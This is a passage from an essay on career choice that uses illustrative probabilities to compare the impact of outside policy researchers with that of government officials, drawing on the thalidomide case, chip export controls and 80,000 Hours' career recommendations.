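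The same kind of invented figures can make the two options equal. Suppose a think-tank researcher has a 60 percent chance of still working on DNA screening when the window opens, because nobody rotates her to another subject. From outside, she can raise the chance that the rule passes only from 40 to 45 percent. If nobody else would have done her work, she adds

0.60 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, as much as the official does. If her donors would otherwise have paid someone just as good, she adds nothing.

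The two jobs often depend on each other, although this comparison treats them as rivals. Kelsey delayed thalidomide long enough for doctors in Germany and Australia to find the evidence that ended its sale. Many more American women would otherwise have taken the drug by then. Without that evidence, Merrell might eventually have worn her down or found a more willing reviewer. The 2022 chip export controls likewise drew on both a university centre's research and an official with the power to act on it.

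80,000 Hours recommends research jobs for people who want to spend most of their time on research, and party politics for people with strong social skills who are happy to commit to a party. It ranks the civil service among the best options for someone who has a good chance of an influential role, can work on one of the most pressing problems and has an advantage over the typical official. Few applicants can know in advance whether they meet these conditions, and many people move between government and outside work. 80,000 Hours reports that in Britain, moving from a private company into the civil service is widely thought to be easier than moving the other way. Someone unsure where to start might consider this, though it matters less to a person who expects to leave for a think tank or a charity.
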